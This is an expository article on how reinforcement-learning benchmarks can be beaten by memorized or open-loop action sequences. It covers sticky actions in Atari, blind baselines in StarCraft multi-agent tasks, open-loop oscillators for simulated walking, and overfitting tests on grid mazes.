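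Ecoffet and colleagues later built the version that uses a trained policy, rather than saved states, to return to remembered places. With the same knowledge of the game, it averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge, more than eight times the best earlier score, so the method works without saved states. The version that loaded saved states had scored almost 18 times as much, but more training might have closed part of that gap, since the policy's scores were still rising at the end of the run.

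### What these agents reveal about the benchmark

The Brute and the first phase of Go-Explore show that memorized actions can score well on the deterministic Atari benchmark, often better than the policies that learning algorithms find. Researchers still use this setting. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026), a language model writes and repeatedly revises Python programs that play five Atari games, all with sticky actions switched off. The programs choose actions based on the positions of objects on the screen rather than simply replaying a list, and the one for Pong is designed to predict the ball's path. But the programs for Breakout and Space Invaders are each tested on a single playthrough, which isn't enough to tell whether a program plays well in general or its revisions happen to suit that playthrough.

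The Brute's success doesn't show that DQN memorized its games. DQN chooses each action based on the last four frames, without a count of the steps so far. It could have learned to respond to enemies wherever they appear, or to associate particular screens on its usual path with actions, as an evolved network can. Its scores fit either explanation, even in Beam Rider, where it beat the Brute.

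## Comparing ways to add randomness: no-op starts, sticky actions and their rivals

The Brute works only if the game repeats itself exactly, and a score from such a game can't show whether DQN also depends on exact repetition. Researchers have therefore tried adding randomness to Atari. Hausknecht and Stone proposed choosing among the methods by testing whether the added randomness lowers the scores of an agent that memorizes but not those of one that already tolerates randomness. Their memorizing agent was memorizing-NEAT, which had evolved without random actions, and their tolerant agent was randomized-NEAT, which had evolved with occasional random actions.

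They ran both agents on 61 games with three kinds of randomness:

- **Random starts:** the game begins with 0 to 499 "do nothing" actions, or no-ops, with each number equally likely.
- **Random actions:** at each frame, a random legal action sometimes replaces the agent's choice.
- **Repeated actions:** the agent's last action sometimes continues for an extra frame.

Random starts changed memorizing-NEAT's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. They also considerably harmed randomized-NEAT's performance. A start with 499 no-ops lasts more than eight seconds, long enough for a motionless player to get into serious trouble in many games.

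Random actions disrupted memorizing-NEAT even at a probability of 0.005 per frame, a tenth of the rate used in earlier Atari studies. Repeated actions hurt memorizing-NEAT just as much and had very little effect on randomized-NEAT, even though that agent had evolved with random actions instead. Repeated actions therefore did best on the test, but the comparison used only one agent of each kind, evaluated once on each game.

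### Random starts

DQN's creators used a much milder random start of 0 to 30 no-ops. Castro (2025) reports in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that 30 is still the default maximum in most implementations. At one no-op per frame, the wait lasts at most half a second, after which the agent has full control of its actions.

After the random no-ops, the rest of the game is still deterministic. *Go-Explore* (2019) points out that random no-ops stop a single memorized sequence of actions from solving a game but leave much determinism to exploit. There are only 31 possible starts, so an agent can store 31 sequences and play the one that fits. If the first screen reveals which start it has, the agent needs to look only once. If several starts look the same at first, it can use one opening for all of them until the screens differ.

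The Brute can handle random starts without modification, because its tree branches on screens as well as actions. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well with random starts. The main drawback is that it needs more training. If the Brute has to search separately from each start, 50 million training frames allow about 1.6 million per start, or seven and a half hours of play.

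No-op starts also add more randomness to some games than to others. They have no effect in Freeway, according to Machado and colleagues. The *Environments* page of the Farama Foundation's ALE documentation lists eight games, including Breakout and Bowling, in which the screen stays frozen until the player presses a button or moves. In these games, a no-op start may do little more than delay the first move.

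*Human starts* offer more variety. The researcher records people playing, picks a set of moments from their games, and starts the agent from one of them at random. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) describes the method as a more elaborate no-op start, in which ALE replays a person's recorded commands before the agent takes over. The agent may begin in a difficult situation that it would never have reached by itself.

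However, the number of starts is fixed and the game is still deterministic after each one, so an agent can memorize a sequence of actions for every start. Machado and colleagues add that the choice of starts can reflect the researcher's biases and make scores hard to compare. For example, an agent can earn up to 21 points in a full game of Pong, but fewer if it takes over late in the game.

Both kinds of random start also allow tricks that depend on perfect timing. Machado and colleagues mention a bug in Q\*bert that an agent can exploit with an exactly timed sequence of actions. The randomness has to continue during play to disrupt such a sequence.

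### Random actions and random frame skips

Random actions affect the whole game, and many learning algorithms already take them occasionally to explore. But a single random action can be disastrous. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, and one hop in the wrong direction can send the character over the edge and lose a life, even if the agent saw the danger and chose correctly.

Hausknecht and Stone also saw a problem with building random actions into ALE. If the software replaced the agent's action or inserted an extra one, reporting this to the agent would require a more complicated interface, but leaving it out would hide information that could matter for learning. They suggested that researchers add the random actions themselves and report the probability they used. The same difficulty applies to repeated actions, and it later affected one of the strongest Atari agents.

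*Random frame skips* change how long each action lasts. OpenAI's Gym, a widely used library of reinforcement-learning environments, adopted this method. According to the Farama Foundation, the older Gym versions of the games repeated each action for two, three or four frames, with equal probability. (*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* gives the range as three to five.)

A memorized list of actions falls out of sync with such a game. Each action lasts three frames on average, with a variance of 2/3. After 100 actions, about 300 frames have passed, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 2/3), or about eight frames. An action meant to dodge a bullet may therefore come an eighth of a second too early or too late, and the error tends to grow as the game continues.

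Machado and colleagues list several drawbacks. The method only works for agents that use frame skipping, and these agents cannot react to anything that happens during an action. The method also complicates discounting, because the same number of actions can take different amounts of time. Each new action takes effect immediately, so the agent has perfect reaction time.

### How sticky actions work

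Machado and colleagues proposed *sticky actions*, which are essentially the repeated actions that Hausknecht and Stone had tested. At every frame, the game repeats the action it executed on the previous frame with probability p, usually 0.25, and otherwise executes the agent's new action.

Sticky actions were designed to be easy to add to ALE without changing the emulator, and to avoid making the games harder for algorithms that don't rely on determinism. The executed action was also meant to depend only on the agent's choice and the previously executed action, so that the game would need to store as little history as possible.

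Suppose an agent has been moving left, switches to right and keeps choosing right. On the first frame, the game moves right with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it moves left again, and the next frame has the same two possibilities. For the old action to last exactly k extra frames, the game must repeat it k times and then accept the new one:

P(delay = k) = pᵏ(1 − p)

With p = 0.25, the new action starts on time in 75% of cases, one frame late in 18.75%, two frames late in 4.7% and three frames late in 1.2%. The average delay is p/(1 − p), which is a third of a frame, or about six milliseconds.

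Machado and colleagues print this formula as (1 − p)ᵏp, apparently swapping p and 1 − p. That version would give only a 25% chance of an immediate change and an average delay of three frames, which contradicts their rule.

If the game last executed "move right" and the agent chooses it again, repeating the previous action has no effect. Sticky actions therefore matter only when the agent changes its action. If a memorized sequence has n changes, the chance that all of them happen on time is 0.75ⁿ, which is about 5.6% for ten changes and about one in three trillion for 100.

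A late action doesn't always spoil the plan, however. If every change can be up to d frames late without affecting the rest of the game, the chance of success is (1 − 0.25ᵈ⁺¹)ⁿ:

| Delay that does no harm | 10 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 0.00000000003% |
| Up to 1 frame | 52% | 0.16% |
| Up to 2 frames | 85% | 21% |
| Up to 3 frames | 96% | 68% |

This is a simplification, because even a harmless delay may slightly change the positions of objects later in the game. But it shows that sticky actions disrupt sequences that need exact timing much more than those that tolerate small delays. Unlike random frame skips, sticky actions also don't make a list of actions drift out of step with the game, because the agent's 500th frame is still the game's 500th frame, however many earlier actions were late.

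Sticky actions work with or without frame skipping. If the agent chooses an action every four frames, the game still repeats the previous frame's action with probability 0.25, independently at each frame. The chance that a new action has no effect in any of the four frames is 0.25⁴, or one in 256.

Machado and colleagues use Q\*bert to explain how sticky actions differ from random delays. Suppose the character is about to land on a cube at the edge of the pyramid and will jump off if the last action continues after the landing. Under sticky actions, the agent can switch to a no-op before landing, and each remaining frame gives the no-op another chance to take effect. If it switches three frames before landing, the chance that the old action is still in force at landing is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. With a random delay, the old action continues until the delay ends, even if the agent has chosen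 a new one, so the character is more likely to jump off.

### What happened to the Brute and DQN

Machado and colleagues repeated their comparison of the Brute, Sarsa(λ) and DQN under the same conditions, but with sticky actions at p = 0.25.

| Game | Brute, without | Brute, with | Sarsa(λ), without | Sarsa(λ), with | DQN, without | DQN, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
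| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost about 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, the two games in which it had beaten both learning algorithms. DQN's largest loss was 11%, in Asterix, and its scores rose slightly in Seaquest and Space Invaders.

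The Brute in this experiment could in principle handle some randomness, because it used its experience to estimate the probability of each outcome for every history and action. But a repeated action can change the next screen and take the Brute to a history it has never stored, where it can only play at random, and this happens many times over a long game.

The Brute's failure doesn't mean that every fixed sequence fails with sticky actions. Always pushing up in Freeway still works.

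With sticky actions, Sarsa(λ) lost between 10% and 19% of its score in every game except Freeway. In Space Invaders, its average fell from 723 to 583, a much larger drop than the variation between its 24 training runs would explain. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute suffered substantially, which is fair by comparison. Sarsa(λ) may still have benefited from determinism before its losses, or sticky actions may have made the games harder even for an agent that responds well to the screen.

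DQN's results show that it can learn to play these five games about as well without exact repetition. They don't show what DQN learned in the deterministic games, because Machado and colleagues trained a new DQN agent with sticky actions. DQN could have memorized parts of a game when that worked and learned to react when it didn't. Testing for this would require training an agent on the deterministic game and then turning on sticky actions without further training. Hausknecht and Stone ran an equivalent test on memorizing-NEAT.

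### Later agents usually score lower with sticky actions

Later studies found a larger drop in performance for deep-learning agents. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) compared DQN with Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, in *Dopamine*, a software package for reinforcement-learning research. Sticky actions typically lowered both algorithms' scores, although Rainbow seemed to do better with them in Space Invaders. Rainbow beat DQN with or without sticky actions.

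Changing the settings can change which algorithm performs best. Castro and colleagues also tested four algorithms in Seaquest, first with the settings from the original publications and then with a common set that included sticky actions. C51 led by a wide margin with the original settings, but IQN led with the common ones. Sticky actions may not have caused the change, because the two sets also differed in several other ways, including whether an episode ended when the agent lost a life.

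The same problem affects a larger comparison in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019), which uses a scale where 0% is a random player and 100% is the human world record. Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20%. When Toromanoff and colleagues trained it under the rules that Machado and colleagues recommend, the median was 2.61%. Those rules include sticky actions, but they also withhold information about lost lives and make the agent choose from all 18 actions in every game, so the drop is the combined effect of all these changes.

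Because of such differences, Ecoffet and colleagues excluded results that used only no-op starts when they looked for the best earlier scores. They also objected that Agent57, the first learning algorithm to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of a standard set, had been tested under easier, mostly deterministic conditions.

Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) ran a clearer test in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*. They trained and evaluated MEME, a more efficient successor to Agent57, both with and without sticky actions. On their scale, 0% is a random player and 100% is the human baseline.

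| Result for MEME | Without sticky actions | With sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Games above the human baseline | 57 of 57 | 57 of 57 |
| Mean score | 4,087% | 3,463% |
| Median score | 1,185% | 1,074% |
| Frames needed to pass the baseline in every game | 390 million | 505 million |

MEME beat the human baseline without a deterministic game, though that baseline is far below the best human play. Toromanoff and colleagues calculated that the median world record is about 4,400% on the same kind of scale.

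Kapturowski and colleagues attribute the lower scores to sticky actions interfering with MEME's extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, rather than to memorization. To judge what is unfamiliar, MEME uses a network trained to predict which action the agent took between one screen and the next. With sticky actions, the game sometimes executes a different action from the one recorded, so some of the training labels are wrong. Stacking several frames into one observation makes this worse, because the executed action can change within a stack.

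Hausknecht and Stone had worried about this hidden information. Kapturowski and colleagues expect that most of the gap would disappear if the labels were correct, but they did not test this. If they are right, an agent can lose points under sticky actions because of how it learns, even if it has memorized nothing. A lower score on its own is therefore weak evidence of memorization.

### Deterministic games are still a common default

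ALE has offered sticky actions since version 0.5.0, with a default probability of 0.25. But most researchers run ALE through other software, which may use a different setting. Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, offers two standard versions of each game, according to the Farama Foundation. EnvPool, which runs many games at once, has its own defaults, as does OpenEnv, which is described in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*.

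| Software | Default probability of repeating an action |
|---|---|
| ALE | 0.25 |
| Gymnasium, "v5" games | 0.25 |
| Gymnasium, "NoFrameskip-v4" games | 0 |
| EnvPool | 0 |
| OpenEnv | 0 |

The Farama Foundation calls the NoFrameskip-v4 games the most popular version. These games are deterministic unless the user adds randomness, usually with no-op starts. The v5 games follow the recommendations of Machado and colleagues. In its documentation, the foundation warns that a sticky-action probability of 0.25 can lower scores, so researchers should check the settings before they compare training results.

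A benchmark's name may not show whether an experiment used sticky actions. Atari 100k, a popular test of how quickly agents learn, limits training to 100,000 agent steps. With an action every four frames, this is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. The limit doesn't specify whether actions are sticky, so a paper still has to state this.

### Playing in real time

In most Atari experiments, the game waits while the agent chooses an action. If the game keeps running instead, delays in the computer or the connection can vary the timing without any artificial randomness. Machado and colleagues call this an *asynchronous environment* and give Minecraft, StarCraft and robots as examples. Such an environment discourages memorization, but the results depend on the hardware and are hard to reproduce. If the connection is fast enough, the environment can become deterministic.

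In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a real-time version with a robot that moves an ordinary Atari joystick. ALE runs on a separate device, and the agent watches the device's small screen through a camera. The system costs less than $1,000.

The system takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to a change on the screen, not counting the time the neural network needs to choose an action. This is about ten frames, or 30 times the average delay from sticky actions. But a constant delay doesn't prevent memorization, however long it is, because the agent can act earlier. A memorized sequence fails only if the delay varies enough to change the outcome. Javed and colleagues did not test memorized sequences.

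Their agent chose actions from the camera image and a summary of its recent actions. It trained on six games, with at least four runs of five and a half hours per game, and improved in all of them. The experiments took nearly 145 hours and needed no human intervention.

Javed and colleagues then took agents that had trained for six hours and moved them to a second robot and joystick of the same design. The agents did worse in all six games, especially those that required precise timing. In Pong, the agent moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. It was responding to what it saw, but its timing suited the first robot. In two of the games, the agents continued learning on the second robot, and their scores improved.

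## Training agents without observations to see what a benchmark requires

Researchers can change what the agent receives instead of changing the environment with sticky actions or random starts. They train one agent normally and another that receives only the time step, then compare the scores. The second agent, called a *blind baseline*, can learn only an open-loop policy.

If the blind agent scores about as well as the normal one, an agent doesn't need observations to reach that score on the benchmark. The normal agent may still respond to them, as the Pong agent examined by Danesh and colleagues did.

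A large gap between the blind agent's score and that of an agent with observations can mean that the environment requires observations or that the blind agent failed to find a good sequence of actions. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, only the second explanation is possible, because some fixed sequence is always optimal. The blind agent's score is therefore a lower limit on the best score an open-loop policy can achieve.

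### Blind teams in StarCraft

Ellis and colleagues used this method on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular benchmark for teams of learning agents. Its 14 scenarios, called maps, are small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Each map starts with the same units in the same positions every time.

They trained blind and normal versions of two leading algorithms. MAPPO is a version of PPO for teams. QMIX extends DQN to teams by combining the agents' value estimates into one for the whole team. Each blind agent received the time step and its own ID number, while the normal agents received their usual observations and the time step. During training, both versions could use the full state of the battle to judge how well the team was doing, but not to choose actions.

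Ellis and colleagues trained blind QMIX only on maps that blind MAPPO had not completely solved. The blind agents did worse overall, but the gap varied widely:

| Result | Maps |
|---|---|
| Blind MAPPO matched normal MAPPO | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| Blind MAPPO won often, but much less than normal MAPPO | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| Blind MAPPO learned nothing, but blind QMIX did well | 2c_vs_64zg |
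| Neither blind algorithm learned a good policy | 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m |

Most of the names list the units. In 2s3z, each side has two stalkers and three zealots, and in 5m_vs_6m, five marines face six.

A blind agent's failure on a map is weak evidence that the map requires observations. If Ellis and colleagues had tested only MAPPO, 2c_vs_64zg would have seemed to require them. Another algorithm might likewise find a blind policy for one of the last four maps.

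At each step, the environment also gave both versions a list of available actions, so the blind agents had a little information besides the clock. A unit can attack an enemy only within shooting range, so the list reveals which enemies are close. The results don't show how much this helped, but a blind agent that uses the list isn't strictly open-loop.

Battles vary little, which helps to explain the blind agents' success. In *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability*, Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2023) plotted the team's observations from the first five steps of 1,000 battles on two SMAC maps, with the agents acting at random. The first observations were very similar in every battle, and the time step alone distinguished them from later ones.

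### Predicting a trained team's values from the clock

Ellis and colleagues also examined normally trained QMIX teams. They recorded 8,192 battles and trained a new network to predict QMIX's estimates of future reward without any information about the units. They then tested the predictions on another 4,096 battles. The typical error was 5% to 10% of the average estimate for most of a battle and peaked at about 15%.

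Even a network that received all the information made some errors, so the extra error from hiding information is a better measure than the total error. On the SMAC maps tested, hiding everything added at most 7 percentage points to the error. The largest increase was on 5m_vs_6m, one of the maps where the blind agents failed.

This test shows that a trained team's battles unfold in much the same way each time, but that doesn't mean the team ignores what it sees, because agents could respond to every enemy movement and still produce similar battles. A small error in the estimates can also hide large differences in behavior. If the best action is worth 10 and the next best 9.8, a 5% error can reverse their order.

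### How SMACv2 made blind agents fail

SMACv2 randomizes the teams and starting positions for every battle. Each team's units come from one of the game's three races, and the software picks each unit at random from three types. In some battles the teams start as mirror images on opposite sides of the map, and in others the enemies surround the agents' team. SMACv2 also gives each type of unit its own sight and attack range.

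Blind MAPPO failed to learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map, even on maps where normal MAPPO and QMIX both won often. Hiding all the information added at least 12 percentage points to the prediction error on every SMACv2 map tested, compared with at most 7 on SMAC.

The agents must now observe something, but perhaps only the starting positions. A third agent that received only the first observation would help show whether that is enough.

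Phan and colleagues created another variant, MessySMAC, which keeps the original maps. Agents take random actions for a set number of steps before each battle officially begins, and the environment sometimes flips the sign of the values they observe. Only the random opening makes memorization harder. Noise in the observations can't affect an agent that doesn't receive them, so it could even favor a blind agent over a normal one.

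### Teams that succeed by convention

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) withheld even the time step from blind agents in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*. In their Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose, and they share a reward for correct predictions. Each normal agent sees the previous actions of two neighbors, while a blind agent sees nothing.

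If every agent settles on a predictable action, the team can score well without looking. Tessera and colleagues call this a *convention*. They tested it by replacing two of the trained agents with partners that followed fixed cycles of actions:

| Type of agent | Score with training partners | Score with two new partners |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Normal, without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
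| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The normal agents did no better than the blind ones at adapting to new partners, which suggests that they too had learned conventions. The mutual information between their observations and actions was also low, but this is weaker evidence on its own, because an agent whose partners always do the same thing has little to respond to.

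Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents with two of the cycling partners, whose cycles began at a random point in each episode. The normal agents with memory learned to predict them, but the blind agents failed. The same kind of network therefore learned to use its observations when the task required it.

For normal agents trained on SMACv2 battles in a faster simulator called SMAX, the mutual information between observations and actions was about 22% of its theoretical maximum, compared with 69% in the card game Hanabi. SMACv2 agents therefore use their observations, but less than the failure of the blind agents might suggest.

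A similar comparison can show whether a benchmark requires memory. In Hanabi, agents without memory scored almost as well as those with it. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) proposes choosing benchmarks where agents score higher if they cope better with hidden information.

### Walking by the clock

Blind agents also earned some reward in several tasks where separate agents control the parts of a simulated robot's body, according to Tessera and colleagues. Walking is a natural case for open-loop control because it consists largely of repeated movements. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested how far a robot could get with a fixed rhythm. Their controller sets the desired position of joint i at time t with an oscillator:

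qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

The joint swings around a central position bᵢ, aᵢ sets the size of the swing, and the shift φᵢ determines when the joint moves relative to the others. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is not, so a leg can swing forward quickly and push back slowly. All joints share these two speeds.

An optimization method called CMA-ES repeatedly tries sets of these parameters and favors those that earn more reward. The equation doesn't depend on the robot's state, so a computer can calculate all the desired positions in advance.

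Raffin and colleagues compared the oscillators with several learning algorithms, including PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained each algorithm for one million steps and also tried the oscillators with three million.

| Task | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 796 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
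| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 2,500 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

Overall, the oscillators used roughly 1/800 as many parameters as PPO and performed about as well, but SAC beat them in every task except Swimmer. (PPO's results for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including the margin of error, so one of them may be a misprint.) In HalfCheetah, the oscillators took two minutes to train on an ordinary processor, while SAC took 80.

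The oscillators can produce only a narrow range of movements, so SAC's lead over them doesn't measure the value of feedback. A list that sets every action separately might score higher than the oscillators. In Swimmer, SAC could have ignored its observations, so its lower score means that it failed to find a good policy that its network could probably represent.

The oscillators also depend on some feedback. They set each joint's desired position open-loop, but a simple controller then compares that position with the joint's actual position and speed to calculate the force to apply. Raffin and colleagues treat this controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually accept position commands.

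### When ignoring sensors helps

Raffin and colleagues then disrupted one of the sensors in the MuJoCo tasks by adding random noise or by fixing its reading at zero or five. SAC's performance fell rapidly. PPO was among the most robust learning algorithms, but its performance also fell. The oscillators were unaffected because they didn't use the sensor.

A new version of SAC, trained with noise on that sensor, performed much better under that noise than ordinary SAC, which had come to depend on the sensor. Raffin and colleagues conclude that the new version had learned to disregard the sensor, which wasn't essential for good performance.

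The results were different when Raffin and colleagues pushed the robots with a force of 5 newtons in a random direction. Each step had a 5% chance of a push, or about 50 pushes per episode. The pushes affected the oscillators, which could not change their rhythm to recover.

Raffin and colleagues also tried both methods on a real four-legged robot the size of a cat, with springs between its motors and legs. They trained the controllers in simulation to move forward as fast as possible for five seconds, without varying the simulator's properties (a technique called domain randomization). They then ran each one ten times on the robot:

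| Controller | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

SAC lost about 95% of its speed, while the oscillators lost about 35%. With fewer than 25 adjustable parameters, the oscillators produced the fastest walking gait recorded for this robot.

SAC had learned to send rapidly changing commands. These worked in the simulator, which did not model the motors' dynamics, but they made the real robot move jerkily and could have damaged its motors. The oscillators' commands were smooth by design. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of smooth commands from the benefit of ignoring sensors, so a closed-loop policy with smooth commands might also have worked.

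A fixed rhythm suits a short run in one direction, where each step can be much like the last. On uneven ground, a foot might land early or late, and the controller wouldn't adjust. Raffin and colleagues note that open-loop control can't recover from a fall and suggest combining a planned rhythm with corrections from sensors.

### Replaying an agent's own actions

A blind baseline tests the environment, but researchers can also test a particular agent by recording its actions and replaying them under new conditions. Zhang, Xia and colleagues did this in a wind tunnel in *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025). Their agent used readings from 64 pressure sensors to move two flaps at the back of a model vehicle. It reduced drag by 3.64%, but replaying the same movements from random starting conditions did not reproduce the reduction.

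The air behind the vehicle switches irregularly from side to side, and the agent moved the flaps to counter it. When those movements are recorded and replayed, they come at the wrong time if the air behaves differently. The replay shows that the agent's success depended on responding to the flow, which comparing training scores could not show.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a standard SAC agent, which held both flaps almost still and reduced drag less than the main agent did. Comparing this SAC agent with a blind one would probably have shown only a small gap, even though observations were valuable in this environment. A small gap is therefore convincing evidence that observations add little only if the agent that receives them is strong.

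### Blind baselines for questions, images and navigation

Researchers also use blind baselines to test whether a model needs an image or a view of its surroundings. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) examined a task in which an agent explores a simulated house to answer a question such as "What color is the car?". A program that never entered the house got 48.45% of the answers right by looking up the most similar training question and giving its most common answer. The best exploring agent scored 53.58% when it started 10 steps from the object, but 44.32% when it started 50 steps away. All but six of the test questions had appeared in training.

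Similar shortcuts remain common in tests of models that read text and images. *MIRAGE* (2026) divides a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and reports average ratios of 60% to 99% across benchmarks. This ratio includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 50% with images on questions with four options, guessing alone would score 25% and give a ratio of 50%.

A model can also benefit when some answers are correct more often than others. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models gave the same answer to every question of a given type when they had no images. They still scored 51% on one type and 43% on another.

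These tests hide the image from an existing model, while a stricter blind baseline is trained without it. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trains a blind model on the text of some of a benchmark's questions and tests it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, this training raised the blind model's accuracy by 17.9 percentage points, which shows that removing the images without retraining had left many of the shortcuts undetected.

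Some recent benchmarks are much harder to solve without observations. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra three times on each of 522 visual tasks without showing it the images or videos. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four on all three attempts, which suggests that most of its successes were guesses.

In navigation, the gap between agents with and without images can depend on how researchers train them. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) tested agents that follow written directions through images of real houses in *Shifting the Baseline*. When the agents always followed the correct route during training, those without images reached the goal in 22.1% of tasks in unfamiliar houses, compared with 19.6% for those with images. When the agents followed their own choices during training, those with images did better, reaching the goal in 21.8% of tasks compared with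 13.9%.

The agents without images still received information about which moves were possible, much like the blind StarCraft agents. They also moved between fixed points on a map. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (2020) removed those fixed points, so agents had to navigate continuous space. Its full model reached the goal in 20% of episodes in unfamiliar houses, while models without vision succeeded in at most 1%.

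A "blind" agent may still receive useful feedback from other senses. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could sense only their own movement and knew where the goal was relative to the start. These agents reached the goal in 95.1% of trials in unfamiliar houses, about the same as an agent with a depth camera (94.0%). Their routes were less efficient, scoring 62.9 against 83.0 on a measure that combines success with path length, so success rates alone would not have shown the benefit of vision.

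These agents were not open-loop, because they could detect a collision when an attempt to move forward produced an unusual change in position. They often followed walls to find a way around. Without memory, they almost never succeeded. Wijmans and colleagues also trained an agent in a single house with coordinates that stayed the same in every episode. It memorized the shortest paths instead of learning to follow walls. It succeeded in every trial in that house and in none elsewhere.

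## Testing ordinary deep learning agents on levels and paths they have not seen

Ordinary deep-learning agents are not designed to memorize, but they can fail on new levels, much as the agent trained in one house failed in others. To check for this, researchers train an agent on one set of levels and test it on another set from the same source. A computer usually generates each level from a number, called a *seed*, so researchers can reserve some seeds for the test. An agent *overfits* if it scores much higher on the training levels than on the test levels.

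An agent that has memorized its levels may recognize a level from what it observes and recall what to do there, whereas the Brute replays a list of actions. Such an agent's policy is closed-loop and may recover from small mistakes, but what it has memorized doesn't help on a level it has never seen.

### Memorizing mazes

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents in small grid mazes. Each maze contains five objects. Two add 1 point each, two subtract 1 point each, and a key adds 0.1 and ends the episode. The agent loses 1 point if it doesn't reach the key within 200 steps, and 0.01 for bumping into a wall. The best possible score is 2.1. The agent sees the whole maze and its own position in it.

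They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on new ones. They also compared two types of neural network. A *convolutional* network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so what it learns about an object in one place carries over to other places. A *fully connected* network has separate connections for each position. The scores below are averages for the three best agents of each type on the simplest mazes, which are empty rooms of 9 by 9 cells.

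| Training mazes | Training score, both types | Test score, convolutional | Test score, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Every group had a perfect training score, so training scores did not predict how an agent would do in a new maze. Test scores depended on the number of training mazes and the type of network.

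Zhang and colleagues randomized the rewards to measure how much the agents could memorize. In each training maze, they reversed the sign of each object's reward with probability p, and kept the same reversals whenever that maze reappeared. At p = 0.5, an object's appearance doesn't predict its value, so an agent can earn a near-perfect score only by recognizing the maze and remembering which objects to collect there.

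The convolutional agents averaged 2.1 points on 100 of these mazes, 2.0 on 1,000 and 1.2 on 10,000. On new mazes they scored below zero, because they had no way to learn which objects were good. They had therefore memorized up to 1,000 mazes almost perfectly, and they needed their observations to do so.

### Why sticky actions can miss overfitting

Zhang and colleagues next trained agents with sticky actions at a probability of 0.25, with random starting cells, or with both. Each setup raised test scores a little, but in the simplest mazes the agents could still memorize random rewards almost perfectly.

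They also used sticky actions and random starts to test agents that had trained without them. Many agents that did badly in new mazes still scored highly in their training mazes under these tests.

The behavior of one agent trained on ten mazes with tunnels helps explain this. In a new maze, it picked up one nearby object and then wandered around the same corner until time ran out. In a training maze, sticky actions sometimes moved it one cell off its route, but it stepped back and collected everything it needed. The agent had chosen its actions partly at random during training, so it had probably visited the neighboring cells before. Zhang and colleagues describe its memory as a "soft" lookup table, which still works after small disturbances.

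When the same agent started a training maze from a distant cell, it got stuck in a corner and finished with a negative score, so random starts revealed its overfitting. Random starts did not reveal the overfitting of another agent, trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards, because it had learned to navigate from any starting point. That agent had memorized which objects to collect in each maze.

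Stronger stickiness didn't help either. In the main version of the test, the game sometimes executed the action the agent had chosen one step earlier, so no action was more than one step late. Even when this happened with a probability of 0.99, the ten-maze agent could earn nearly the full reward in a training maze. In the other version, the game sometimes repeated the last action it had *executed*, as Atari's sticky actions do. When the probability of a repeat was 0.99, the game hardly ever accepted a new action, so every agent failed. At each setting of either version, agents trained on 10 mazes scored almost the same as agents trained on 10,000.

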